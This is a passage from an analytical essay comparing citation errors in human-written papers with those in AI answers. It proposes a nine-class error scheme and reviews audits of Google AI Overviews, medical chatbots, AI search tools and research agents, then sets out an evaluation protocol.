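Corrections after publication are rarer still. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues flagged, none of them because of the fabricated references. A November 2025 paper in a Springer Nature journal cited an article that doesn't exist and credited it to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions. The journal hadn't updated the paper a year later, according to *A year later, Springer Nature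 journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (Retraction Watch, 2026).

Newer models may slow the rise. In one 2023 test, ChatGPT fabricated 55% of the references it produced. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely made up references, though some still did. Any improvement will take a while to reach journals, because papers take time to appear and some authors will keep using older models.

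Fabricated references are still much rarer in journals than quotation errors. Even at the fabrication rate that Zhao and colleagues found, a biomedical reference is about 30 times as likely to contain a major error as to be fabricated. The two rates overlap less than one might expect, because the older audits mostly left out sources that the auditors couldn't find. Jergas and Baethge subtracted such references from the total, and de Lacey and colleagues set aside 21 of their 300 as unverifiable. An auditor who followed the same rules today could drop a fabricated reference instead of counting it as an error. A fair comparison between an AI system and the 17% figure therefore has to report fabricated references separately, or leave them out for both the AI system and the human authors.

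The human baseline is also becoming harder to measure. The quotations in the 2025 meta-analysis date from 2022 or earlier, and Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI. A new audit of journal articles would measure the combined work of people and AI, in unknown proportions. Older papers are therefore the better sample for comparing AI systems with people working without them.

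## A common classification of citation errors

To compare citation errors made by people and AI systems, we need one set of error classes that fits both. Otherwise, an audit of a medical journal and a test of an AI system can both find that 20% of citations are wrong while counting different kinds of errors. The audit may count references to review articles as errors and leave out references that nobody could find, while the test may include dead links and missing citations.

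### Schemes already in use

Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, classified real errors by human authors. Five life-science students compared 3,063 citations with the full text of the 100 highly cited papers they pointed to. The errors had these labels:

| Label | Meaning | Grade | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict | The source states something incompatible with the claim | Major | 3.0% |
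| Not substantiate | The source is relevant but doesn't support everything in the claim | Major | 7.9% |
| Irrelevant | The source contains nothing relevant | Major | 7.1% |
| Oversimplify | The claim oversimplifies or overgeneralizes the finding | Minor | 3.6% |
| Misquote | A number is wrong | Minor | 1.2% |
| Indirect | The source took the information from another work | Minor | 2.7% |
| Etiquette | It is unclear what the author took from the source | Minor | 13.6% |

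The errors add up to 39.2% of the citations. Leaving out "etiquette", a category that Sarol and colleagues introduced, lowers the figure to 25.6%, so about a third of the errors count as errors only if the definition includes that category.

If a citation fits several labels, the highest one in the table applies. *How Are Citations Wrong?* takes an example from this work in which an author wrote that 32% of patients dropped out of care before starting HIV treatment. The source gave 23%, apparently included early deaths in that figure, and cited another paper for it. Labeling the citation a "misquote" records the wrong number but not the second-hand source.

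*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) put 202 questions to three legal research tools with retrieval, and to GPT-4 without it. It classified a correct answer as "grounded" if valid sources supported its key claims, "misgrounded" if the cited sources didn't support them, and "ungrounded" if it cited nothing for them. For example, an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*.

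Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was either incorrect or misgrounded. By this definition, Westlaw's tool hallucinated in about a third of its answers, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI did so in just over a sixth. These rates are now out of date, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test.

When an answer is wrong, the scheme doesn't assess whether the cited sources support it. It therefore can't distinguish a tool that misread a good source from one that accurately repeated an outdated source, although these errors need different fixes. A joint classification of claims and citations should record whether each claim is true separately from any fault in its citation.

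### Nine classes

| Class | What is wrong | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | The cited work or page never existed | Major |
| Unreachable source | It exists, but the reader can't open it | Minor |
| No support | The source doesn't address the claim | Major |
| Contradiction | The source states something incompatible with the claim | Major |
| Overstatement | The claim is stronger or broader than the source | Minor, or major if the missing limit defeats the main point |
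| Wrong detail | A name, number or date is wrong | Minor, or major if the main point depends on it |
| Second-hand source | The source only reports someone else's finding | Minor |
| Misplaced marker | The source belongs to a different claim nearby | Minor if the right source is in the same paragraph, otherwise major |
| Missing citation | A claim that needs a source has none | Minor, or major if the conclusion rests on it |

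A person might invent a reference to fill a gap in an essay, and in 2023 a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. References with wrong details are borderline cases. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) describes a reference that appears to be to a full paper on pages 333–334 of a neurology journal, but is really to a conference abstract on pages A333–A334 of a supplement. If the details lead to a recognizable work, as they do here, raters should record a bibliographic mistake and check the claim against that work.

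A web page cited in a journal article or an AI answer may go offline before someone checks it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that 10.1% of the addresses cited by OpenAI's deep-research tool failed to open, but about two-thirds of those had a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Raters can count a failed address as unreachable if it has an archived copy and as nonexistent if it doesn't, though this will count some real pages as nonexistent because nobody archived them. Raters should also check the claim against any archived copy they find. A page that blocks only automated visitors counts as reachable, since a person can still open it.

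Some cited sources have nothing to do with the claim. One paper cited a study of moth pheromones to support a claim about the use of organic materials in electronics. *How Are Citations Wrong?* attributes this and thousands of similar citations to an error in the system that turns article identifiers into links. Other sources are closer to the topic but still don't support the claim. For example, Lexis+ AI described the "equity clean-up" doctrine but cited a case that discusses only the "clean hands" doctrine. If a source supports only part of a sentence, raters should split the sentence and classify each claim separately.

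A source contradicts a claim when it contains a statement that can't be true if the claim is. One author wrote that mice in a cited study had no human ACE2, a protein the coronavirus binds to, in the gut, but the study found it there, most abundantly in the colon. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Doo v. Packwood* had found a restriction on using a building as a grocery store potentially unenforceable, but the court had reversed that finding. Raters need to read past the first matching passage. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a case that describes the law, but the court in that case struck it down.

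Overstated citations often drop a "may" from the source's claim. A paper on a muscle disease proposed that certain protein deposits "may represent early changes", and Greenberg found a later paper citing it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first. An overstatement can also drop a limit on where a claim applies. Ask Practical Law AI wrote that the rule admitting a dying person's statement as evidence could in theory apply to any case, but the rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases. To grade an overstatement, raters can restore the missing qualifier or limit and check whether the writer's main point still holds.

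*How Are Citations Wrong?* has a separate category, "over-specific", for claims that are too narrow. Its real example is a paper that justified holding three focus groups by citing "recommended" numbers. The cited study had only counted how many groups other researchers held, and the median was five. This example seems to fit better under overstatement, because the paper treated a description as advice. The researchers who did the cited study later found the same kind of mistake in about half of 205 articles that cited it.

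A detail is wrong if replacing one name, number or date makes the claim match the source. The HIV figure nearly fits this definition, but correcting it fully would also mean mentioning the deaths. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. The cited passage describes an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. Replacing "the court" with "the defendant" fixes the sentence, but the error is still major because a company's announcement isn't a ruling.

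The HIV figure is also second-hand. An answer from Lexis+ AI about abortion law was second-hand too, because it relied on a later case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The later case was still valid, but the Supreme Court had overturned *Casey*. A review article is the original source for its own pooled estimates but a second-hand source for the results of the trials it describes.

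Citation markers can end up in the wrong place during editing, for example when an author inserts a sentence about side effects between a sentence about dosage and its reference. Baethge and Jergas note that revisions can make references out of date in this way, and they advise placing each reference directly at its claim. The AI answer that cited a document about penguins for a claim about polar bears contains the same kind of error. If the source doesn't support any nearby claim, the right class is "no support".

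Finally, a citation is missing when a careful reader could doubt a claim and no nearby marker clearly covers it. A typical example in human writing is a disease's prevalence stated without a reference. Baethge and Jergas found no audit that had measured missing citations, so comparisons with the human baseline should exclude this class. Westlaw's tool stated an exception to the equity clean-up doctrine without a citation. The wording came from a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point, and the case appeared only in the search results below the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations in a second pass and suppresses cases flagged as bad law. They couldn't see inside the system, but if they are right, some of the claims most likely to be false have no citation.

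### Errors that each order tends to produce

The experiments that compared the two orders mostly scored support as a whole and didn't sort the failures by kind. Much of this table is therefore inference:

| Class | Order more at risk | Likely mechanism | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | Either, if the model writes the reference itself | The model predicts a plausible title or address | Occurrence measured, mechanism inferred |
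| Unreachable source | Either | The search index lists pages that have gone offline | Occurrence measured, mechanism inferred |
| No support | Draft-then-cite, if it must cite something | The system attaches the nearest page to a claim that no page supports | Low support measured, mechanism partly inferred |
| Contradiction | Either | A similarity search overlooks a "not", or the writing model misreads a page | Misreading observed, the rest inferred |
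| Overstatement | Either | A draft from memory or a summary of notes drops a limit | Inferred |
| Wrong detail | Draft-then-cite | The model recalls a wrong number, and the search finds a page with the right one | Inferred |
| Second-hand source | Draft-then-cite | A search for the claim's wording finds pages that repeat it | Inferred |
| Misplaced marker | Retrieve-then-write | The model has several sources in view and picks the wrong one | Measured |
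| Missing citation | Draft-then-cite, if it can abstain | The search finds nothing good enough | Follows from the design |

The evidence is strongest for misplaced markers. In tests by Djeddal and colleagues, the model often had a supporting document in its context but didn't cite it. Missing citations are also common in retrieve-then-write systems with several agents, because markers get lost when text passes from one agent to another. In the two systems with stronger models that Hirsch and colleagues tested, the errors of agents early in the chain were mostly hallucinations, while the orchestrator's were mostly citation errors.

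Systems that retrieve documents before writing, as all three legal tools did, can also differ greatly in their errors. Magesh and colleagues judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 61% of Westlaw's. The researchers judged the causes from outside the systems, using the lists of retrieved documents, and one answer could have several causes. Still, the results suggest that the search and the model matter as much as whether a system retrieves documents before or after writing.

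A check that covers only whether links work and lead to relevant content will miss many unsupported claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested deep-research agents and found that over 94% of their links worked and over 80% led to relevant content, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the cited facts.

### Errors with no close counterpart

People make some citation errors for reasons that don't apply to a language model. Paper mills sell citations to researchers who want to look influential. People also add references to a paper's electronic record that don't appear in the paper. *How Are Citations Wrong?* mentions a case study in which at least 9% of the references had been "sneaked" in this way. An AI answer has no such record to alter, although website owners may try to get their pages cited in one.

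Some citation errors are specific to AI systems. These systems sometimes cite internal notes that readers can't open, as MS-Agent did. They can also produce a made-up web address that resembles real ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* suggests that this happens because models blend patterns from the pages they retrieve, but could not test this. Unlike a published paper's reference list, AI citations can also change from one run to the next, so an auditor who repeats a question may not find the error again.

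### When each citation is passable

A weak finding can become an accepted fact even if a rater would pass nearly every citation to it. Greenberg traced this in 242 papers about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The papers discussed the belief that patients' muscle fibers produce and are injured by beta amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease.

Four papers with original data supported the belief, and six contained data that weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Accurately citing a supportive paper is not an error, and citing a review that describes the supportive papers is at worst a minor one. But readers who followed the citations would rarely have reached the conflicting data. Greenberg calls this pattern "citation bias", and uses "amplification" for the growth of a belief through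 citations to papers that contain no data on it.

Reviews amplify a belief because they multiply the routes to the same evidence. If 20 papers cite a review that cites four experiments, 80 chains of citation lead from those papers to the same four experiments. In Greenberg's network, 95% of all chains passed through four reviews by one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. The number of supportive chains rose 777-fold to 220,553, but the citation count is the better guide because the chain count exaggerates the growth.

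Outright errors spread through the same network. Greenberg calls it "citation diversion" when an author cites a paper but changes its meaning. Three papers cited one of the critical studies as confirming the belief, and over the next ten years those three citations became part of 7,848 supportive chains. "Citation transmutation" is when a hypothesis comes to be presented as fact, as happened with the early protein deposits. Of 37 citations for the claim that the protein builds up before other changes, nine led to papers that didn't address the timing.

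Greenberg studied how the belief spread and didn't test whether it was true. Others have applied the method to other topics. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same distortions in 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The paper isn't neutral, since it describes a "frenzy of mutual citation", but it does identify a skeptical article that the network had cited only twice.

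To detect this kind of error, a rater has to follow the chain of citations to its end. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* did this for claims about food and water, looking for chains that end in a paper that either makes the claim without a citation or doesn't make it at all. We can classify such an error as major for the claim, even if we wouldn't classify any single citation in the chain as a major error.

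AI answers could repeat the problem in one step by citing three web pages that all depend on the same weak study. This seems more likely when a system searches for the wording of a finished claim, because pages that repeat the claim will match best. This explanation is an inference.

### Three sentences classified

Suppose a paper reports a 12-week trial in 412 adults over 65 with mildly raised blood pressure. The group that walked for 30 minutes a day finished with a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) 5 mmHg lower than the control group's, with a confidence interval of 2 to 8. Three sentences in an AI answer cite this paper.

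An AI answer might say, "In a 12-week trial, daily walking lowered older adults' systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg," when 8 is the upper end of the confidence interval rather than the estimated effect. This error is a wrong detail. It is minor if the point is that walking helps, but major if the answer goes on to conclude that walking works better than a drug that lowers pressure by 6 mmHg.

The sentence "Daily walking also reduced the number of strokes" is a major error of the "no support" class because the paper doesn't mention strokes. Walking may well prevent strokes, and a rater can record that separately, but this trial isn't evidence for it.

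Raters could reasonably disagree about the claim "Regular walking lowers blood pressure in people with hypertension" when the cited trial covered only older people with mild hypertension. Some would accept it as an ordinary summary, and others would call it an overstatement. A strict rater might choose "no support", since the paper has no data on most people with hypertension. Adding the trial's limits back to the claim and checking whether the main point survives helps if we know who asked. For a 70-year-old user with mild hypertension, the main point survives and the error is minor at most, but for a 35-year-old with severe hypertension, the error is major.

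Sarol and colleagues had trouble with the same boundary, between "oversimplify" and "not substantiate". Their raters reached a kappa of only 0.31 on the labels, up from 0.18 in the first round. Magesh and colleagues got 0.77, but they used only three outcomes for each answer (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated). The raters for *How Are Citations Wrong?* got 0.63 and 0.76 on two small samples with up to ten labels, but they had the relevant passage, and most of the errors were deliberate distortions of correct citations. Counts for individual classes of natural errors will be rough.

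Current models have similar difficulty. *How Are Citations Wrong?* tested eight of them, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations. The models separated correct citations from incorrect ones well, with F1 scores above 89% averaged over the two groups. When they had to choose among all ten labels, the best average F1 score was 60%. Claims with only partial support were among the hardest to label, with F1 scores between 19% and 43%. The models also missed some wrong names because they silently corrected them before judging the citation.

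## Error rates in deployed AI systems beside the human baseline

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, are probably the AI-written text with citations that most people see. Two research teams audited them in 2026. One found that the cited pages supported 89% of the claims, and the other found about 57%.

### Trending searches

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 searches from Google's lists of trending queries between March 13 and April 21. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A Grok model split the overviews into single claims, rewrote each claim so that it made sense alone, and compared it with the text of all the pages that the overview cited. The median overview cited eight pages. The model used these labels:

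| Label | Example claim | What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars are due to end around 10:30 p.m. | The end time for 2025 and the usual length of the ceremony | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a director | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another | 1.4% |
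| Incorrect | The Artemis II mission orbits the moon | The spacecraft loops around the moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted the clear and vague claims as supported, which left 11.0% of the 98,020 claims unsupported. For 4.1% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the pages conflicted, and for 7.0%, the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address it. A strict reader would probably reject the vague claim about the Oscars, because the 10:30 figure belonged to the previous year. If only clear claims count as supported, the unsupported share rises to 15.4%.

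The 11.0% could also be too high. About 14% of the citations led to social media and video sites, which the researchers didn't try to read. They calculate that the rate would fall to roughly 5.3% if those pages supported every contradicted or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them. That assumption is very generous, since a video that agrees with a claim doesn't remove the contradiction on another cited page. Counting only the omitted claims in those overviews as supported gives about 6.7%.

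Weather forecasts also inflated the rate of unsupported claims. The cited pages supported only 48% of the claims in the climate category, mostly because Google takes temperatures from a live feed and the pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them.

The unsupported claims were concentrated in some overviews. The average overview had 13 claims, and 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. If errors were independent, that figure would be about 22%. In 205 overviews (2.7%), fewer than half of the claims had support.

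Two annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. This is reassuring about the claims the model rejected. But only 40 of the checks covered the 87,204 claims it accepted, so a modest rate of wrongly accepted claims could have gone unnoticed. The splitting step also missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews, so the audit did not assess them.

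### Health questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions over three days in September. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI, and half of them were longer than 31 words. Google showed an overview for 96.4%. Agnoli and colleagues treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, which gave them 24,060 statements:

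| Kind of statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Cited, with a verdict on support | 50.6% |
| Factual, with no citation | 20.8% |
| Heading or conversational text | 17.8% |
| Cited, but no readable page supported it and at least one page was unreadable | 10.9% |

A small classifier called HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements in the first row as supported. Human coders judged 100 statements and found support for 67, while HallOumi classified 54 of the same 100 as supported. After correcting for the classifier's errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements had support. The confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, largely because the correction depends on those 100 judgments.

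One unsupported statement in the overview was advice to a parent to keep their child awake after the child had bumped their head. None of the cited pages included that advice.

Overviews had no citations for 17.6% of the questions in the high-risk group, which included possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% of those in the low-risk group. Question length explains much of the difference. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the figures were 7.5% and 4.3%.

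Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that physicians wrote for each question. The overviews received 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these made at least one such claim.

An overview's grade was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with the share of its statements that had support. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, at 40.4% and 39.2% for accuracy and completeness combined. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the cited pages may be out of date or differ from the physicians' advice, that Gemini may rely more on its training than on the pages, or that the system may write its answer first and then look for citations that agree. Their data can't distinguish between these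 explanations.

Another explanation is that the two scores measure different things. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and checking the statements that are present can't detect it. Classifier errors would also weaken any correlation, and the shorter questions did show a slight one (0.06). The result is a good reason not to treat citations as a sign of accuracy, but weak evidence that Google's system cites after writing.

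### Why the two audits differ so much

The audits measured the same product five months apart, but almost every other choice was different:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending queries, about half on sports | Health questions, many of them long |
| Unit | A single claim | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages that can support it | Any page cited in the overview | Only the pages attached to that statement |
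| If a cited page is unreadable | The claim counts as unsupported unless another page supports it | The statement is left out unless another page supports it |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi, an 8B classifier |

The subject alone doesn't explain the gap. In the audit of trending searches, health had the highest support of any category, at 94.8%, based on only 74 overviews. Difficulty may explain some of it. Agnoli and colleagues found that support fell from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex. They also cite a test featured in *The New York Times*, in which the same classifier found support for 67% of statements in AI Overviews on other questions. Differences in the questions could therefore account for up to 20 percentage points of the gap, but that test may have differed in other ways too.

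The rule about which pages count as support probably matters a lot. Suppose an overview cites eight pages, and the page that supports a sentence about dosage is attached to a sentence about side effects instead. Xu and colleagues would count the dosage sentence as supported, but Agnoli and colleagues would not. Counting any available document would have almost doubled the score of the 3B model that Djeddal and colleagues tested, though Google's system may misplace fewer citations than that model did.

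Splitting the text into single claims also raises the score. If 89% of single claims have support and errors are independent, a sentence with three claims is fully supported 70% of the time, and one with five claims 56% of the time. The real drop would be smaller because errors cluster. Agnoli and colleagues also made their rule more lenient by passing a statement if at least half of its factual sentences had support.

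Treating unreadable pages the same way in both audits would instead widen the gap. If Agnoli and colleagues had counted statements citing those pages as unsupported, as Xu and colleagues did, their uncorrected figure would have fallen from 47% to 39%.

The checkers also differed in how much text they could read at once. Grok received all the cited pages together. HallOumi read each page in windows of 1,600 tokens and passed a sentence only if a single window supported it, so it would often miss support spread over two pages or distant parts of one page. The correction for classifier errors should account for some of this, and it closes about 10 points of the gap. Google may also have changed the system between April and September. Running both methods on the same overviews would show how much each choice contributes.

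### Chatbots and medical sources

Reported rates of unsupported answers are often high because they count whole answers rather than individual claims. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions with a pipeline called SourceCheckup. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by their sources. A response fails this test if a single statement lacks support. By the same standard, 58% of the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked would fail, although 89% of the claims in the overviews had support.

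The statement-level figure is easier to compare. About 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. SourceCheckup passes a statement if any source in the response supports it, which is similar to the rule about pages for trending searches. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, says the researchers chose this rule because they often couldn't tell which source a model meant for which statement. GPT-4 was the judge, and it agreed with the majority verdict of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources.

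The models in these tests are now old. In the 2024 version, models without web access gave working addresses for only 40% to 70% of their sources. GPT-4 with search rarely invented addresses, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support.

Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports on a medRxiv preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues, who had three models write 270 review articles on cardiology with web search turned on. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

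In 77% of the problems, a PubMed identifier led to a different article from the one in the reference. If the title and authors are right, these are closer to bibliographic mistakes than to quotation errors, although Yesil Science describes the threat as real papers "cited for claims they never actually made". Outright fabrications made up 0.6% of the problems, or roughly a dozen references.

Shin and colleagues also tested an automated check on 270 references that experts had already judged. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the others. Models seem to need a check like this. The Decoder reports that CiteAudit, an open-source citation checker, has shown that commercial models are poor at finding their own bad references.

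### Finding the source of a news excerpt

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt, and published the results in March 2025 as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took an excerpt from each of ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article among the first three results.

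The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, but it expressed doubt in only 15 of its responses and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, sometimes even when it had named the right article.

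These rates don't measure unsupported claims, because the tools weren't writing answers from sources. The task is closer to the search step of draft-then-cite, and it should be easier because the source contains the exact words. The results are from early 2025, with each query run once, but they still show that a search tool can fail to find a page that an ordinary search finds easily.

The scoring reflected publishers' interests as well as readers'. A tool was marked down if it linked to a republished copy on Yahoo News instead of the original. A reader can still check the text on the copy, but the publisher loses the visit and the credit. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, so the right response to some queries was to decline.

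### Links from research agents

Research agents can cite more than a hundred pages in one report, and readers are unlikely to open them all. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested links in answers to 100 research questions from DeepResearch Bench. Software tried each address and looked up the ones that failed in the Wayback Machine. The results for five of the ten systems were:

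| System | Links | Failed, no archived copy | Failed, archived copy exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The paper counts a failed link with no archived copy as invented. On that basis, it reports that the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links at a lower rate than the average search model, so the evidence that agents in general are worse comes only from Gemini's.

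The paper calls its rates lower bounds, but it counts a real page as invented if nobody archived it, which raises the rates. Excluding addresses that refused automated visitors has little effect in either direction, because 99.7% of the excluded addresses it checked with a real browser were live.

A second test used expert questions in 32 fields and newer models, which have also since been replaced. The share of links that failed for any reason was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. GPT-5.1 cited about four times as many pages per question as Gemini, but its failure rate was about twice as high.

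Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the three models could call a link checker and revise their answers, the share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The starting rate was nearly double the earlier figure for GPT-5.1 and about half of it for Claude, because this test used a sample of the same questions and classified failed links differently.

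The checker also couldn't classify about 20% of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude. In a browser test of 600 unclassified links, 89% were live or at least reachable, so perhaps another 2% of those models' links were dead. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, the research agents' working links often led to pages that didn't support the claims they were cited for.

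### Comparing these rates with human authors

The human baseline from medical journals is 16.9% of quotations with any error and 8.0% with a major one. Each AI result has a nearest human figure, but none is an exact match:

| AI result | Nearest human figure | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 11.0% of claims unsupported (Xu and colleagues) | 8.0% major errors | Any cited page can support an AI claim, and the claims are mostly simpler |
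| About 43% of cited statements unsupported (Agnoli and colleagues) | 8.0% major errors | The AI unit can be a whole paragraph, and a classifier judged it |
| About 30% of statements by GPT-4o with search unsupported (Wu and colleagues) | 8.0% major errors | Any cited page can support a statement, and uncited statements count |
| 11.5% to 29.6% of references faulty (Shin and colleagues) | 24% with bibliographic mistakes in the 1985 audit | The human errors include trivial ones such as misspellings |

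The rate of major errors is the better comparison for tests of whether a source supports a claim. The 16.9% includes slightly wrong numbers and, in many audits, citations of reviews instead of original studies. Most AI checkers would accept those citations. But the checkers don't separate major from minor errors, so an AI error total will include some wrong details that a human auditor would call minor.

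The 11.0% is not good evidence that AI Overviews for trending searches are about as accurate as medical authors, although the error rates are close. Confirming who won an Oscar is much easier than confirming a finding from a clinical trial. The audit also favors the AI system by accepting a claim if any of the cited pages supports it. An equivalent audit of a journal article would accept a claim if any paper in the reference list supported it, even if the author had cited a different one. However, the 11.0% may overstate the AI system's errors, because some of it comes from weather forecasts and from videos that the audit did not read.

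Attached citations probably fail more often in AI Overviews for hard health questions than in medical papers. In the most direct test, human coders checked 100 statements against only the attached citations and found 33 unsupported. Given sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 43%, which is still three to five times the average rate of major citation errors in medical papers.

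It is uncertain how much more often citations fail to support the claims in AI answers than in human writing. Strict raters can find much higher error rates among human authors, as Sarol and colleagues did when they found major errors in 18% of citations to highly cited biomedical papers. The coders also lacked clinical expertise. Journal articles have usually been peer reviewed, so they are a demanding comparison for a summary that a search engine writes in seconds. Health websites written by people might be a fairer comparison, but their citations may not have been audited in a comparable way.

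Having the same raters judge human and AI text without knowing which is which avoids most of these problems. A 2024 test of PaperQA2, a system from the research organization FutureHouse that answers questions from scientific papers, came close to this design. The system wrote encyclopedia-style articles about human genes, and experts judged statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles. Roughly one in seven statements in the AI articles had a citation that didn't support it, compared with about one in four in the Wikipedia articles.

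That result favors AI, unlike the health audit, which favors people. The two are compatible because PaperQA2 was a specialized system that searched scientific papers, and Wikipedia's gene articles are a narrow part of a volunteer-written encyclopedia. FutureHouse also tested its own system, and raters may have recognized the AI articles by their style. The result is outdated as a measure of what AI can do, but the test's design is a much better way to compare people with AI than setting a product audit beside a meta-analysis.

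### What product audits can't reveal about the order

Vendors rarely disclose when their products assign citations, so these error rates don't show whether it is better to cite during or after writing. Google says AI Overviews are "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results", as Xu and colleagues quote it. That could describe a system that writes from the pages or one that writes an answer and then finds pages to support it. Google also says the system works in tandem with its search ranking, which suggests that it retrieves pages before writing, but it could still add the links afterward.

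The choice of pages doesn't show whether Google finds its sources before or after writing, either. Xu and colleagues found that almost 30% of the cited domains didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results, and Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews cited only 44% of the top five results. Google must therefore use something besides the ordinary ranking to select pages. It could run extra searches before writing, search separately for each finished sentence, or do both.

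The low rate of invented links from OpenAI's research agent also doesn't show when the agent adds its citations. The agent may be restricted to citing pages it has visited, which would prevent invented links whether it added citations while writing or afterwards.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest comparing the overviews with Gemini's answers when it has no access to search. This comparison would help show how much of an overview could have come from memory. To find out when the system attached each link, researchers would need Google's logs or a version of the system in which they could change when it attaches links.

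## How to design an evaluation

The two audits of Google's AI Overviews got very different results partly because they defined a claim, a source and a failure differently. A team has to settle these definitions before it collects any data, or nobody will be able to compare its error rate with another. A workable protocol has these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of questions.
2. Put each question to the system, and save the answer and every page it cites.
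3. Split the answers into claims, and record which sources each claim cites.
4. Prepare human-written passages in the same way and mix them in.
5. Have two raters judge every claim for support and severity without knowing who or what wrote it.
6. Settle their disagreements with a third rater.
7. Count uncited claims and unreachable pages separately from unsupported claims.

### Questions and saved pages

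If a team samples questions at random, its result applies to all the questions it sampled from, but not to other kinds of questions. For example, an error rate for trending searches, about half of which concern sports, is of little use for judging health advice.

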